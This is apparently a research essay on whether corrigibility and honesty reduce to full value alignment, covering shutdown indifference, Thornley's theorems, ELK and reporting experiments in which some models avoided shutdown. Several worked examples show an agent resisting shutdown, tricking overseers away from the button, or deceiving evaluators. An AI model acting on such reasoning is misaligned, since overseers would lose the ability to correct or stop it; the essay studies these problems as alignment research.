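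Leike and Samin therefore accept much the same reduction. Each expects that a safe AI able to do enough alignment research would lead to a solution of V. Leike concludes that people should build one, because it is "a more modest goal", as he put it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Samin concludes that it can't be a modest goal. A little arithmetic shows why the reduction can't settle this. Write cost(V) for the work that V takes by the cheapest route, cost(S) for the work that S takes, and r for the work of getting from S to V. Then the reduction establishes that

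cost(V) ≤ cost(S) + r.

Suppose r is 50,000 hours. Someone confident that V takes at least a million hours must conclude that S takes at least 950,000, while someone confident that S takes only 100,000 hours must conclude that V takes at most 150,000. Both have used the inequality correctly, but they disagree about how many hours S takes. Evidence about how hard it is to build a trustworthy research assistant would therefore do more to resolve their disagreement than another argument for the reduction.

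### Why a shared obstacle is not enough

Many arguments for alignment-completeness identify a difficulty C that anyone solving either S or V would have to overcome, such as the fragile learning described in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*. In reduction terms, C reduces to both S and V. But this doesn't give a reduction from V to S, so it doesn't show that S is as hard as V.

An example from complexity theory shows that two problems can share an obstacle without being equally hard. Let C be satisfiability, S independent set and V the halting problem. C reduces to S, by way of 3-SAT, and also to V. But V does not reduce to S. A program can solve any instance of independent set, given enough time, by trying every group of k vertices. If the halting problem reduced to independent set, that program could be used to solve it, but no program can solve the halting problem. S is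 therefore strictly easier than V, even though they share C, which nobody knows how to solve quickly.

How much the choice of target matters depends on how much work each target needs beyond the shared obstacle, C. Suppose C would take 100 years of research, after which S would take another 10 and V another 1,000. S would then take 110 years in total and V 1,100, so anyone who could manage with S should start there. If V needed only 20 years beyond C, the totals would be 110 and 120. C would be most of the work for either target, so the choice would hardly matter.

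Supporters of the claim therefore also need the premise that V reduces to C, meaning that little work remains once someone has overcome C. Since C reduces to S, V would then reduce to S as well, and the hardness half follows.

Yudkowsky may have had a reason for believing something like this premise. *The alignment problems* interprets him as holding that all powerful thinking has essentially the same structure. If so, anyone who understood minds well enough to solve one hard alignment problem would also know how to solve many others. The essay casts doubt on this uniformity and says the details will probably depend on facts about training that nobody can yet predict. If that is right, people may learn to align modest systems well before they understand minds in general.

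V may also reduce to several problems together without reducing to any one of them. The essay takes an example from Christiano, who separates low-stakes situations, where no single mistake is a disaster, from high-stakes ones. Its author thinks solutions to both would point towards a solution of the whole. Neither problem would have to be alignment-complete, and each could be much easier than V.

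### No agreed instances

Everyone who works on 3-SAT agrees on what an instance is. In alignment, an instance might be a situation an AI faces, a design somebody wants to make safe, or a finished AI somebody wants to inspect. Each choice gives a different problem. An inspector who must tell whether *any* given program is safe has to handle deliberately confusing ones, whereas a builder can choose to make only programs that are easy to understand.

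Unless the instances are fixed, people can also produce reductions just by redescribing a problem. Researchers often distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal to train an AI on, from inner alignment, which is making sure the trained AI adopts that goal. *The alignment problems* points out that anyone can turn an outer alignment failure into an inner alignment failure by wrapping a dangerous AI in a harmless outer program and calling the combination "the AI". The danger is unchanged, but someone could use this trick to claim to have proved that all of alignment reduces to inner alignment.

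Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, avoids this difficulty by defining the instances first. Young asks whether an AI can verify that it has correctly interpreted the rules meant to govern it, and turns this into a decision problem about statements with ambiguous terms. Each term has two possible meanings, so 20 terms have 2²⁰, or about a million, combined readings. Constraints limit which meanings can go together. The terms correspond to the variables in a 3-SAT formula, and Young proves that the problem is NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT.

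The theorem that checking ambiguous rules is NP-complete is a properly stated completeness claim on a subject connected with AI safety, but it relates the problem to satisfiability, not to full value alignment. A fast way to check ambiguous rules would also give us a fast way to solve 3-SAT, but it would not show us how to make an AI care about the rules.

Some writers doubt that V is a single problem. In *Alignment is infinite*, kaarelh argues that it is confused to think of alignment as a finite problem that a future textbook could solve, and compares it to mathematics, which people will never finish. Having infinitely many instances doesn't by itself make a problem unsolvable, since 3-SAT has infinitely many and a single algorithm solves them all. The objection is serious only if new situations always require new ideas, so that no method could ever solve V. In that case, no subproblem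 that people can solve is alignment-complete, because solving it would have to yield a solution to V.

### No agreed measure of cost

A reduction is informative only if it requires little extra work. Suppose there were no limit on extra work and people could eventually solve V by some route. Then V would "reduce" to tic-tac-toe, because a team could build a perfect tic-tac-toe player, ignore it, and spend the next century solving V. Complexity theorists face a milder form of this problem. If P equalled NP, almost every problem in P would count as NP-complete, because the polynomial-time step that translates an instance could also solve it.

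There are some candidate measures of the resources alignment requires. Nayebi counts bits, in a model that also has definite objectives and tolerances. Samin's measure, hours of thought, is closer to what most people in the dispute care about, but hours of thought are much harder to count.

Complexity theory is less useful here than its vocabulary suggests, because it measures how long an algorithm takes to run, not how long people take to discover it. A fast algorithm for satisfiability might be ten lines long and still take another century to find. People who ask whether corrigibility is easier than full value alignment mostly want to know how much work it would take to discover a solution to each, and there is no existing theory of that. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes a human who can reliably solve the problems in P and nothing beyond them, and works out which harder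 classes of problem various training schemes could reach with that human's help. The results compare the power of the schemes, not the amount of research needed to make any of them safe.

The time allowed can also decide which problems belong to a class. Replying to McCarthy, Chow noted that people take years to write great novels or do first-rate mathematics, but only hours to translate a text or play a game of go. He thought deciding validity belonged with the slow tasks, because humans do best at it when they work for years as a large community. Someone who defined AI-completeness by what a community achieves over years might exclude translation. A claim of alignment-completeness would also have to state how much time is allowed, since a reduction that takes forty years is of little use to people who expect superhuman AI in five.

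### No first complete problem

Karp could prove many problems complete because Cook had already provided the first. The participants in the 2007 thread never agreed on a first complete problem for AI. Chow suggested writing great novels or, more controversially, producing first-rate original mathematics. James Hirschorn answered that mathematics was demonstrably not AI-complete if the test was publication in a leading journal. He preferred the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory leave open. Shipman listed several more, including translating English to Chinese, recognising letters in any possible typeface, and Turing's imitation game, which he called "practically the definition" of AI-complete.

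That last suggestion shows how a first complete problem can be trivial. In alignment, V is complete by definition, since it reduces to itself. Nobody has published a counterpart to Cook's theorem, which would start from a precise definition of V and reduce V to a problem that doesn't mention human values.

### No quick way to check a solution

A certificate for an NP problem can be checked quickly, so you can safely accept one from a known liar once you've checked it. There is no known certificate of this sort for the statement "this method yields AIs that pursue what humans value".

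A completeness claim doesn't strictly require a quick way to check solutions. Theorists have found complete problems for many classes not known to allow quick checking. Checking matters to alignment mainly because of the reduction in which an AI does the remaining research, since people have to decide whether to believe its results. The effort of checking is part of r, and if it is large enough, the reduction saves no effort overall.

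Leike expected checking to be manageable because "evaluation is easier than generation". A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post linking to his proposal, replied that this fails in the case that matters, because selecting the research that looks most promising to human reviewers also selects for research that fools them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth traces a much wider disagreement with Christiano to whether checking is easy. He guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. When Wentworth supposes the same, delegating work to AIs looks fundamentally viable to him too, and most of his other conclusions move close to Christiano's.

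Outside alignment, checking work is sometimes harder than producing it and sometimes easier. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Preparation can make checking much faster. A marker with the answer key to a mathematics competition can grade an answer at a glance. Shipman's Busy Beaver game falls in between. Each player writes a program of a fixed size and proves that it eventually stops, and the program that runs longest wins. A referee can quickly verify both proofs but may have no feasible way to find out who won.

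Alignment research probably contains work of all these kinds. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of it are easier to evaluate than others. If an AI claims to have found a flaw in a safety test, people can often check the claim by reproducing the flaw. A claim about what people would value after long reflection is much harder to test. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* argues that if an AI told us what morality requires, we would have no way to "check the proof", so we would have to assume that the AI was already aligned.

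How much this matters depends on what S guarantees. If S is the problem of building AIs that answer honestly and almost never fail, a team that has solved it can rely on the answers without checking each one. But it is hard for the team to confirm that it has solved S, because that requires a test that a dishonest AI could not pass.

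## Corrigibility: do the reductions work?

Writers on alignment mean several things by "corrigible", and whether corrigibility is alignment-complete depends on which one they mean. The most modest version is an AI that shuts down when told to and doesn't interfere with its shutdown button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that the AI must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and that it must repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Christiano expects a corrigible AI to help people find and fix its faults. Anthropic uses the word more loosely. *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (Davis, 2026) reports that the document Anthropic wrote to shape the character of its Claude models uses the word for deference to human judgement. Developers hope to train this behaviour, but it isn't a formal property.

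### Does a corrigible AI already know what people value?

Let V again be full value alignment, and let S be corrigibility. For hardness, V must reduce to S. One way to argue for this, which we can call the knowledge route, has four steps:

1. A corrigible AI does not manipulate its overseers.
2. Almost anything a capable AI tells people will influence them, so it must distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence.
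3. The distinction depends on which influences the overseers would object to, and so on what they value.
4. Someone can extract this knowledge and build an AI that acts on it, which solves V.

The middle steps are fairly convincing. Suppose an AI proposes a plan for managing a region's water and has room to mention only ten of its thousand consequences. If it doesn't mention that the river's fish will die, the overseers may approve a plan they would have rejected. To avoid misleading them, it has to know which consequences matter most to them. People could even recover a ranking of all thousand by repeatedly asking it to report only the more important of two consequences, which would take about 10,000 questions.

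Designers can't easily avoid the problem by listing forbidden tricks. Soares and colleagues considered an AI that gains from misleading its programmers but is penalized for deception. It would have reason to look for ways to change their beliefs that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that whether an AI is resisting shutdown depends on human preferences, since an AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not.

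Davis gives a reason to doubt that all this amounts to knowing human values. People want friendship, liberty, sweets and much else that an alien would find arbitrary, but any alien who built an AI would want to be able to steer it. The rule "let your creator steer you" may therefore be much simpler than human values, even if an AI needs some facts about its overseers to apply it.

The knowledge route also depends on unstated choices. Someone must decide who the overseers are, and whether an influence counts as manipulation if they would object to it beforehand but not afterwards, as is often the case when manipulation succeeds.

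The fourth step is the most likely to fail. A warehouse AI could know exactly what its managers would object to as misleading without knowing how to divide water between farms and a river. It could also avoid doubtful cases by saying less, though that would make it less useful. Even complete knowledge of what people value wouldn't be enough, because V requires an AI that acts on that knowledge. A very capable AI would probably learn what people value whether or not it was corrigible.

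### Asking a corrigible AI to solve the rest

The other way from S to V, the research route, applies Leike's plan to a corrigible AI. It doesn't need the AI to know people's values at the start:

1. A team builds a corrigible AI that is capable of alignment research.
2. The team asks it for a method of building AIs that satisfy V.
3. The AI looks for one and reports what it finds without misleading anyone.
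4. The team checks the method, or has good reason to trust it.
5. The team uses the method.

An AI that merely accepts shutdown may fail at the third step. In Soares and colleagues' model, the AI pursues a goal that its programmers wrote as a first attempt and don't trust. If that goal is to make paperclips, the AI makes paperclips until someone switches it off, and does no research. The research route needs something closer to Christiano's version, in which the AI helps its operators.

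It also needs suitable overseers. A corrigible AI might obey a thief who took control of it just as it would obey its builders. Honest overseers could ask for the wrong thing, such as an AI that makes people report being satisfied. They also have to recognise a good answer, which is the step most likely to fail.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a trial-and-error version. People keep correcting a corrigible AI, perhaps 10,000 times, until they arrive at a "sovereign", an AI so good that nobody would want to stop it. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is a sovereign, and people always recognise it but also wrongly approve one in 100 of the flawed attempts. They would then approve about ten flawed AIs for every good one, so the first AI they approve has about a 9 per cent chance of being good. They can recover from a wrong approval if they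 keep the power to correct the AI, but V is supposed to make later correction unnecessary.

MIRI adds that overseers can't test an AI under the conditions that matter most. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces MIRI's analogy of a man whom someone wants to make dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still overpower him. An AI may likewise behave differently once it can escape control.

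### A fully aligned agent that refuses to shut down

Membership is the question of whether a solution to V yields a corrigible AI. Even an AI with the right values might not stop when people want it to. Suppose an agent wants exactly what its overseers want. Shutting it down gains 1,000 if it is about to do harm and loses 100 if it would have done useful work.

The overseers ask the agent to stop. If it puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent, it expects shutdown to bring 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 100 = −45, so it resists. At 10 per cent, it expects 100 − 90 = +10, so it accepts. The threshold is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If the overseers put the chance at 20 per cent, they expect shutdown to bring +120. The overseers and the agent have identical values but disagree about the facts.

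If the agent's estimate is better than the overseers', resisting an order to stop serves people well on average. A corrigible agent would stop anyway, because the overseers can't tell a trustworthy agent from a misaligned one that is equally confident.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives an AI a reason to accept shutdown by making it uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a request to stop as evidence that something is wrong. Suppose our agent starts with a 5 per cent estimate that its action is harmful, and its overseers would ask it to stop in 90 per cent of harmful cases and 30 per cent of harmless ones. Their request raises its estimate to about 14 per cent, and it accepts shutdown. If they would ask in 60 per cent of harmless cases, the estimate rises only to about 7 per cent and it still resists. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either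 the AI or the human more information can make the AI wait for the human more often or less often.

People may also value having an AI obey them. If obedience is worth 60, the agent at 5 per cent expects to gain 15 by stopping, but at 0.1 per cent it expects to lose about 39, so it resists. A fully aligned agent weighs obedience against everything else people care about, so it will sometimes disobey.

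### Fully updated deference

The agent may also have a better option than stopping. When the chance of harm is 10 per cent, it expects to gain 10 by accepting shutdown. Suppose it could instead refuse, spend an hour checking whether its plan is harmful, and drop the plan if it is. If the check is always right and the delay reduces its payoff by 5, it expects to gain 0.1 × 1,000 − 5 = 95, so its uncertainty gives it a reason to investigate rather than accept shutdown.

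Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues against using uncertainty to produce corrigibility. In its example, an AI thinks three goals are equally likely to be right and starts on the first. When it sees its programmers heading for the off switch, it rules that goal out. The other two conflict, so letting people shut it down and pursue the right one may be better than pursuing a compromise between them. But the AI would do better still to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the beginning.

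The consequences are worse if the AI has the wrong kind of goal. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, since they know the colour and it doesn't. Once the AI asks and learns that the colour is red, it has no further reason to defer to them.

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, defended the approach. He compared giving an AI a way to learn human values to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is real progress over guessing a root. He also argued that an AI that started with weak assumptions and learned gradually would let people switch it off. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he objected that a wrong rule doesn't help with shutdown,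 and a perfect rule gives "a perfect Sovereign, but it still doesn't let you shut it down".

If the rule for learning values is correct, V reduces to building an AI that follows it, and corrigibility is less urgent. If the rule is wrong, the AI can become as resistant to correction as one with a fixed goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) constructs cases in which a learner with an incorrect model of its reward ignores the shutdown button, prevents people from using it, or presses it itself. Designers need corrigibility when they have made a mistake, and in that case uncertainty about values doesn't make it easier to get.

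Membership can still hold, because a fully aligned agent could build a corrigible one, just as it could build a question-answerer. The aligned agent might refuse if it expected the wrong overseers to take control. So membership fails if the aligned AI must itself be corrigible, but it's plausible if a reduction is allowed to use the AI's work or its builders' methods.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formally reduces the shutdown problem, which is narrower than corrigibility, to a special case of the assistance game, in which an AI tries to serve human preferences that it doesn't fully know. The reduction adds one bit to every action to indicate whether the AI shuts down. A general method for assistance games would therefore also handle shutdown, but the reverse need not hold.

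### Building an agent that leaves the button alone

Researchers who study shutdown formally aim for much less than V, and even that has proved difficult. In the three-step model used by Soares and colleagues, the AI acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The designers must combine the AI's normal goal with a separate shutdown goal so that it obeys the button without trying to influence whether the button is pressed.

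Suppose an AI values normal operation at 100 and shutdown at 60, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. Its expected value is 92. If it can trick them into never pressing the button, at a loss of 5, its expected value rises to 95, so it tricks them. If it values shutdown at 150 instead, it has a reason to make them press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Setting both values to 100 removes the problem only until the AI's prospects change and the values are no longer equal.

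*Utility indifference*, an idea from Stuart Armstrong, keeps the balance by adjusting the payment for shutdown. If someone presses the button, the AI receives a correction equal to

(what it would expect from its normal goal if nobody pressed the button) − (what it would expect from its shutdown goal if someone did).

The AI then expects the same total utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved that it will shut down when someone presses the button and won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. Until someone presses it, the AI plans as if nobody ever will, which causes two failures.

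The first concerns other machines. Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take one extra second. The AI won't do it, because the correction cancels any penalty for machinery that keeps running after a shutdown, however large the penalty is.

The other failure involves a coin toss that gives the AI 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches the toss. It could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the AI expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, as though the arm could change how the coin lands.

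Later proposals address some of these faults. *Human Control* (2023) describes *causal indifference*, which gives an AI no reason to influence an instruction but does give it a reason to prepare for every instruction and to avoid building machines that ignore shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to modify any goal so that the AI obeys the shutdown button and doesn't interfere with it, with an extension that covers the AIs it builds. If this works for any goal, even making paperclips, then the builders of a corrigible AI would not need to know what people value, which counts against a reduction from V to shutdown.

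### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley has proved three theorems about why useful agents tend to interfere with the button. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and one that prefers what happens when it is pressed will try to get someone to press it. The second theorem concerns how often an agent has such a preference. Suppose an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of those pairs.

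"Complete" here describes an agent's preferences and is unrelated to NP-completeness. If an agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between two options, it regards them as exactly equal, so slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. Under the third theorem, more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent gives up discovering 50 facts now so that it can prevent a shutdown and discover 101 later.

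Thornley's solution is to train agents whose preferences are incomplete. For example, someone might have no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, and still have none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley wants an agent to have preferences only between lives of the same length, and to choose randomly between lives of different lengths. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer life. Trainers can encourage this by reducing the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length. His argument that such an agent won't resist shutdown applies even to an agent that wants only paperclips.

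Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that researchers have trained small agents this way in grid worlds where the agents collect coins and can press a button to prolong the game. The agents scored almost perfectly, but the score compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the game length it chose. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 1,000, an agent that chooses each half the time averages about 500 coins and still gets a perfect score. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that such an agent can still fail to be corrigible, because it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

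*Absolutist AI* (2023) abandons indifference and proposes an AI that would prefer nobody pressed the button but has a duty not to interfere. Thornley doubts that trainers could be confident that the AI's aversion to interfering was general enough. An AI that has learned not to block the button might still hide its mistakes or build a decoy button.

### Is corrigibility unnatural?

In online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI again argues that corrigibility is "anti-natural" because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and an overseer's correction is an obstacle to whatever the AI is trying to do. It adds that exceptions for overseers would be fragile, and that training a very capable AI to be very corrigible would probably make it either less capable or less corrigible.

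MIRI also regrets calling its central puzzle the shutdown problem. It wanted an AI that could accept one more bit of information about its preferences without deleting the mechanism that receives it, manipulating the answer, or guessing the final result and ignoring later corrections. This suggests a reduction from V to S that uses many corrections. If an AI reliably accepts one bit, people can send it more, and 40 bits can pick out one goal from about a trillion. But someone still has to write a list that contains the right goal and know which bits to send. This reduction therefore has the same weak point as the research route, because the overseers must recognise the answer.

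The evidence for MIRI's view is only suggestive. MIRI held workshops on the puzzle with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody had a really good idea. MIRI accepts that the search was far from exhaustive. One commenter on MIRI's statement argued that the difficulty comes from treating agents as maximisers of a fixed utility function, a description that fits neither people nor language models well. Soares and colleagues had already suggested that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation.

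Thorstad's 2026 paper challenges the line of reasoning in MIRI's statement, though it doesn't respond to the statement directly. He points out that Thornley's first theorem describes agents that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that normally prefers to keep running might stop when asked, because it takes the request as a sign of danger and because it cares about respecting people's wishes. To conclude that an AI would resist being stopped on the way to a catastrophe, one has to assume that it badly misunderstands human preferences or hardly cares about them.

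Thorstad is right that the theorem needs this extra assumption. But MIRI wants corrigibility to protect against AIs whose values have gone wrong, possibly very wrong. A dog that already cares what its owner wants is a much easier case. If training reliably produces AIs with at least that much concern for people, corrigibility in emergencies could be far easier than V.

Experiments give some support to each side. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three 2025 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models never avoided shutdown when told exactly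 how to comply. A commenter from Palisade Research, which ran the original experiments, replied that confusion can't explain all the results, since moving the instructions to the developer's prompt made resistance more common. No model in the study was about to cause serious harm, so the results are weak evidence about shutdown in a catastrophe.

### The answer for each definition

In the table, a reduction may use an AI's work and its builders' methods. "Easier" means that V would yield the target, but not vice versa.

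| What "corrigible" means | Does it yield V? | Does V yield it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts shutdown, whatever its goal | No, someone must still supply the right goal | Probably | Easier |
| Never manipulates its overseers in any situation | Only if people can extract its knowledge of values and make an AI act on it | Probably | Probably easier, but complete if the knowledge route works |
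| Helps people correct it and does alignment research well | Yes, if people ask the right questions and can check the answers | Probably | Complete, on those conditions |
| Usually defers to people, as a trained habit | No | Probably | Easier |

If we count only the AI, with no further work by anyone, neither accepting shutdown nor satisfying V guarantees the other. The paperclip maker with a working off switch doesn't satisfy V, and the fully aligned agent that estimates a 5 per cent chance of harm doesn't accept shutdown. Nayebi's guarantees also support "easier", because they leave it to a human to judge what is worth doing.

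The best candidate for completeness is the corrigible AI that helps with research, but much of its power comes from its research skill. An equally corrigible AI with a schoolchild's research skills would leave its overseers with nearly all of V still to solve.

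## Honesty: do the reductions work?

A corrigible AI could do a great deal of alignment research, but its overseers would still have to judge the results. An honest AI looks like a way around this, because people who can believe what an AI tells them have less to check. How much this helps depends on what "honest" means. The word covers at least three targets:

- A *sincere* AI never asserts anything it disbelieves.
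- A *non-deceptive* AI never creates a belief that it takes to be false, whether through a lie, a misleading truth or a convenient silence.
- A *forthcoming* AI reports everything relevant that it knows.

Suppose an AI advises the managers of a region's water supply during a drought. It proposes pumping groundwater from under the coast, which it expects will keep everyone supplied through the summer. It also expects that seawater will seep into the aquifer and ruin the wells of 4,000 households about six years later. The managers ask whether the plan will leave anyone without water this summer. A sincere AI can answer "no" and stop there. A non-deceptive AI sees that the managers would take a bare "no" to mean the plan is safe, so it adds that the plan has later effects, though it may decline to describe them. A forthcoming AI tells them that it expects the wells to be ruined.

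In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) use "honest" to mean sincere. They place avoiding misleading truths and being informative under a wider ideal, "broad truthfulness", which they consider too vague to enforce as a standard. They also distinguish sincerity from *truthfulness*, which requires an AI's statements to be true, whatever it believes. Training could give a sincere AI convenient false beliefs. If a pump manufacturer rewards an AI adviser both for sincerity and for calling pumps harmless, the adviser may come to believe that they are.

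### Checking plans by asking questions

Let V again be full value alignment, and let S be one of the three kinds of honesty. To reduce V to S, people could use an honest AI to check plans:

1. Get a plan from an AI.
2. Ask the honest AI what will happen if people carry it out.
3. If the answer is bad, reject the plan and go back to step 1.
4. Carry out the first plan that passes.

This would be a Turing reduction, with many calls to the honest AI. People would ask it only for forecasts and make the value judgements themselves, unlike in the argument about asking an oracle "What should I do?" Evans and colleagues suggest both kinds of question, though they call their ideas about using truthful AI for alignment particularly speculative.

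Suppose the managers check the groundwater plan with a sincere AI. They ask whether the taps will run dry this summer, whether the work will injure anyone, and whether any farm will lose its supply. The AI answers "no" each time, and they approve the plan. Six years later the wells turn salty, a risk nobody had asked about. The AI never said anything it disbelieved.

The managers could instead ask a catch-all question: "Will this plan cause anything we would object to if we knew about it?" A sincere AI that expects the wells to fail can't answer "no". If it refuses to answer, the managers can treat the refusal as a reason to reject the plan. So a sincere AI, asked the right question, can warn them nearly as well as a forthcoming one. Evans and colleagues describe a similar method, "truthfulness amplification", in which people ask a truthful AI whether a trusted third party would judge its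 last statement misleading.

To answer the catch-all question, the AI must predict what the managers would object to, so it must know much about their values, though it needn't share them. The true answer will nearly always be "yes", because every plan has some effect that somebody dislikes, such as the noise of the pumps. The managers therefore need to know how bad the worst effects are, and how likely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. By that definition, if the AI thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the wells would fail, its honest answer to "What will happen to the wells?" would be that they will survive, so the managers would have to ask for the probability to learn of the risk.

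The reduction works only if the AI also answers questions, and answers them capably. If S required only sincerity, an AI that refused every question would solve it. An AI that had never worked out what happens to emptied ground near the sea would sincerely report no danger. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the honest answers of a capable enough AI with enough information are exactly the true ones. S must therefore include a high level of capability to yield V.

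### Where the procedure needs more than honesty

People don't have to think of the right questions to ask a forthcoming AI, but it can volunteer far too much to read. If the region has 300,000 households and the AI describes the plan's effect on each in 20 words, its report would be six million words long, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need 400 hours to finish it. The AI therefore has to choose which consequences to mention, and Evans and colleagues point out that it can mislead people this way without saying anything false. To choose well, it must judge what matters to its readers, just as a corrigible AI must when it tries not to manipulate its overseers.

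The risk also depends on how the planner chooses plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 does serious harm that the managers don't think to ask about, but gets the best answers to all the questions they do ask. A planner that picks plans at random would propose it once in 10,000 tries on average, while one that searches all 10,000 for the best answers would propose it first. The harder the planner searches, the more the managers depend on having asked about everything important.

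A further difficulty is that carrying out a plan involves many small decisions. If running the pumps takes 1,000 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to check, the managers would need about 83 hours a day to check them all, or more than ten people working full time. Evans and colleagues suggest using people's evaluations to train another AI to act. But that AI might behave differently in situations nobody evaluated, so people would have to find out whether it was safe.

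Evans and colleagues propose asking a truthful AI whether there is any situation in which it would knowingly do something its user would disapprove of. A truthful AI waiting for a chance to seize power would have to confess or refuse to answer. However, an AI made of many interacting parts may not know how it would behave, in which case its honest answer would only be a guess.

Honesty also doesn't stop an AI from doing harm. In another of their examples, an AI tries to maximize its user's bank balance while remaining truthful. It might steal from other people's accounts and admit it when asked. The plan-checking procedure would prevent the theft only if someone asked beforehand and could stop the AI.

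### Eliciting latent knowledge

All of this assumes people already have an honest AI. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train one. The problem, ELK for short, is to get an AI to report what it knows about things people can't see for themselves.

In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people favour the sequences whose forecast footage looks good. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense register the tampering. ARC wanted to add a *reporter* that would use the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still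 there?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. It might become what ARC calls a *direct translator*, which translates the predictor's information into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers when people can tell what happened, but only the direct translator reports tampering that is good enough to fool people.

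Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose engineers label 1,000 computer programs as correct or faulty, and mislabel ten because they always overlook one kind of bug. An AI that reports the truth matches 990 of their labels, while one that predicts the engineers' opinions can match all 1,000, so training favours the second. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that, if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every AI that does as well as possible in training is a simulator. They also prove that training may produce a simulator even when every label is correct, if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method doesn't distinguish between AIs that score equally well.

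The theorem about perfect labels doesn't show how often this would happen. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour the direct translator for other reasons, such as simplicity. The translator might be simpler because it can reuse the predictor's work, whereas a simulator has to model a person's reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues replied that if the predictor represented the world atom by atom, translating its knowledge into statements about diamonds might be more complicated than simulating a person. The proof avoids this translation problem by assuming that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

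ARC considered many training methods and found none that worked in every case it could imagine. It then held a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes totaling $274,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). By April 2022, Mark Xu of ARC thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a complete solution at about one in three. This is evidence about how hard S is, but it leaves open whether V reduces to S.

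### What ARC thought a solution would give

Christiano and colleagues claimed that a solution to ELK "may be sufficient" for outer alignment (choosing a safe goal to train an AI on) if it worked no matter how training shaped the AI and was combined with other techniques. They sketched a way to choose that goal without asking the AI which outcomes are good.

People would ask only plain factual questions about the near future, such as whether a person will have eaten, whether she will be unhurt, and whether the figure on camera is really her. Each person would use the answers to choose which possible version of tomorrow's self to trust with further decisions. The AI would predict whom that version would choose next, and so on through a long chain of increasingly wise successors, the last of whom would judge the AI's actions. The water managers would leave it to people who had thought for much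 longer to decide how much ruined wells matter compared with a dry summer. Meanwhile, the AI would keep everyone safe and keep their options open.

The plan makes large assumptions. Keeping people safe must be fairly easy even while the AI pursues complicated plans, and people must be willing to let the AI wait for their successors' conclusions. Each person in the chain must also choose sensibly, because small errors could accumulate.

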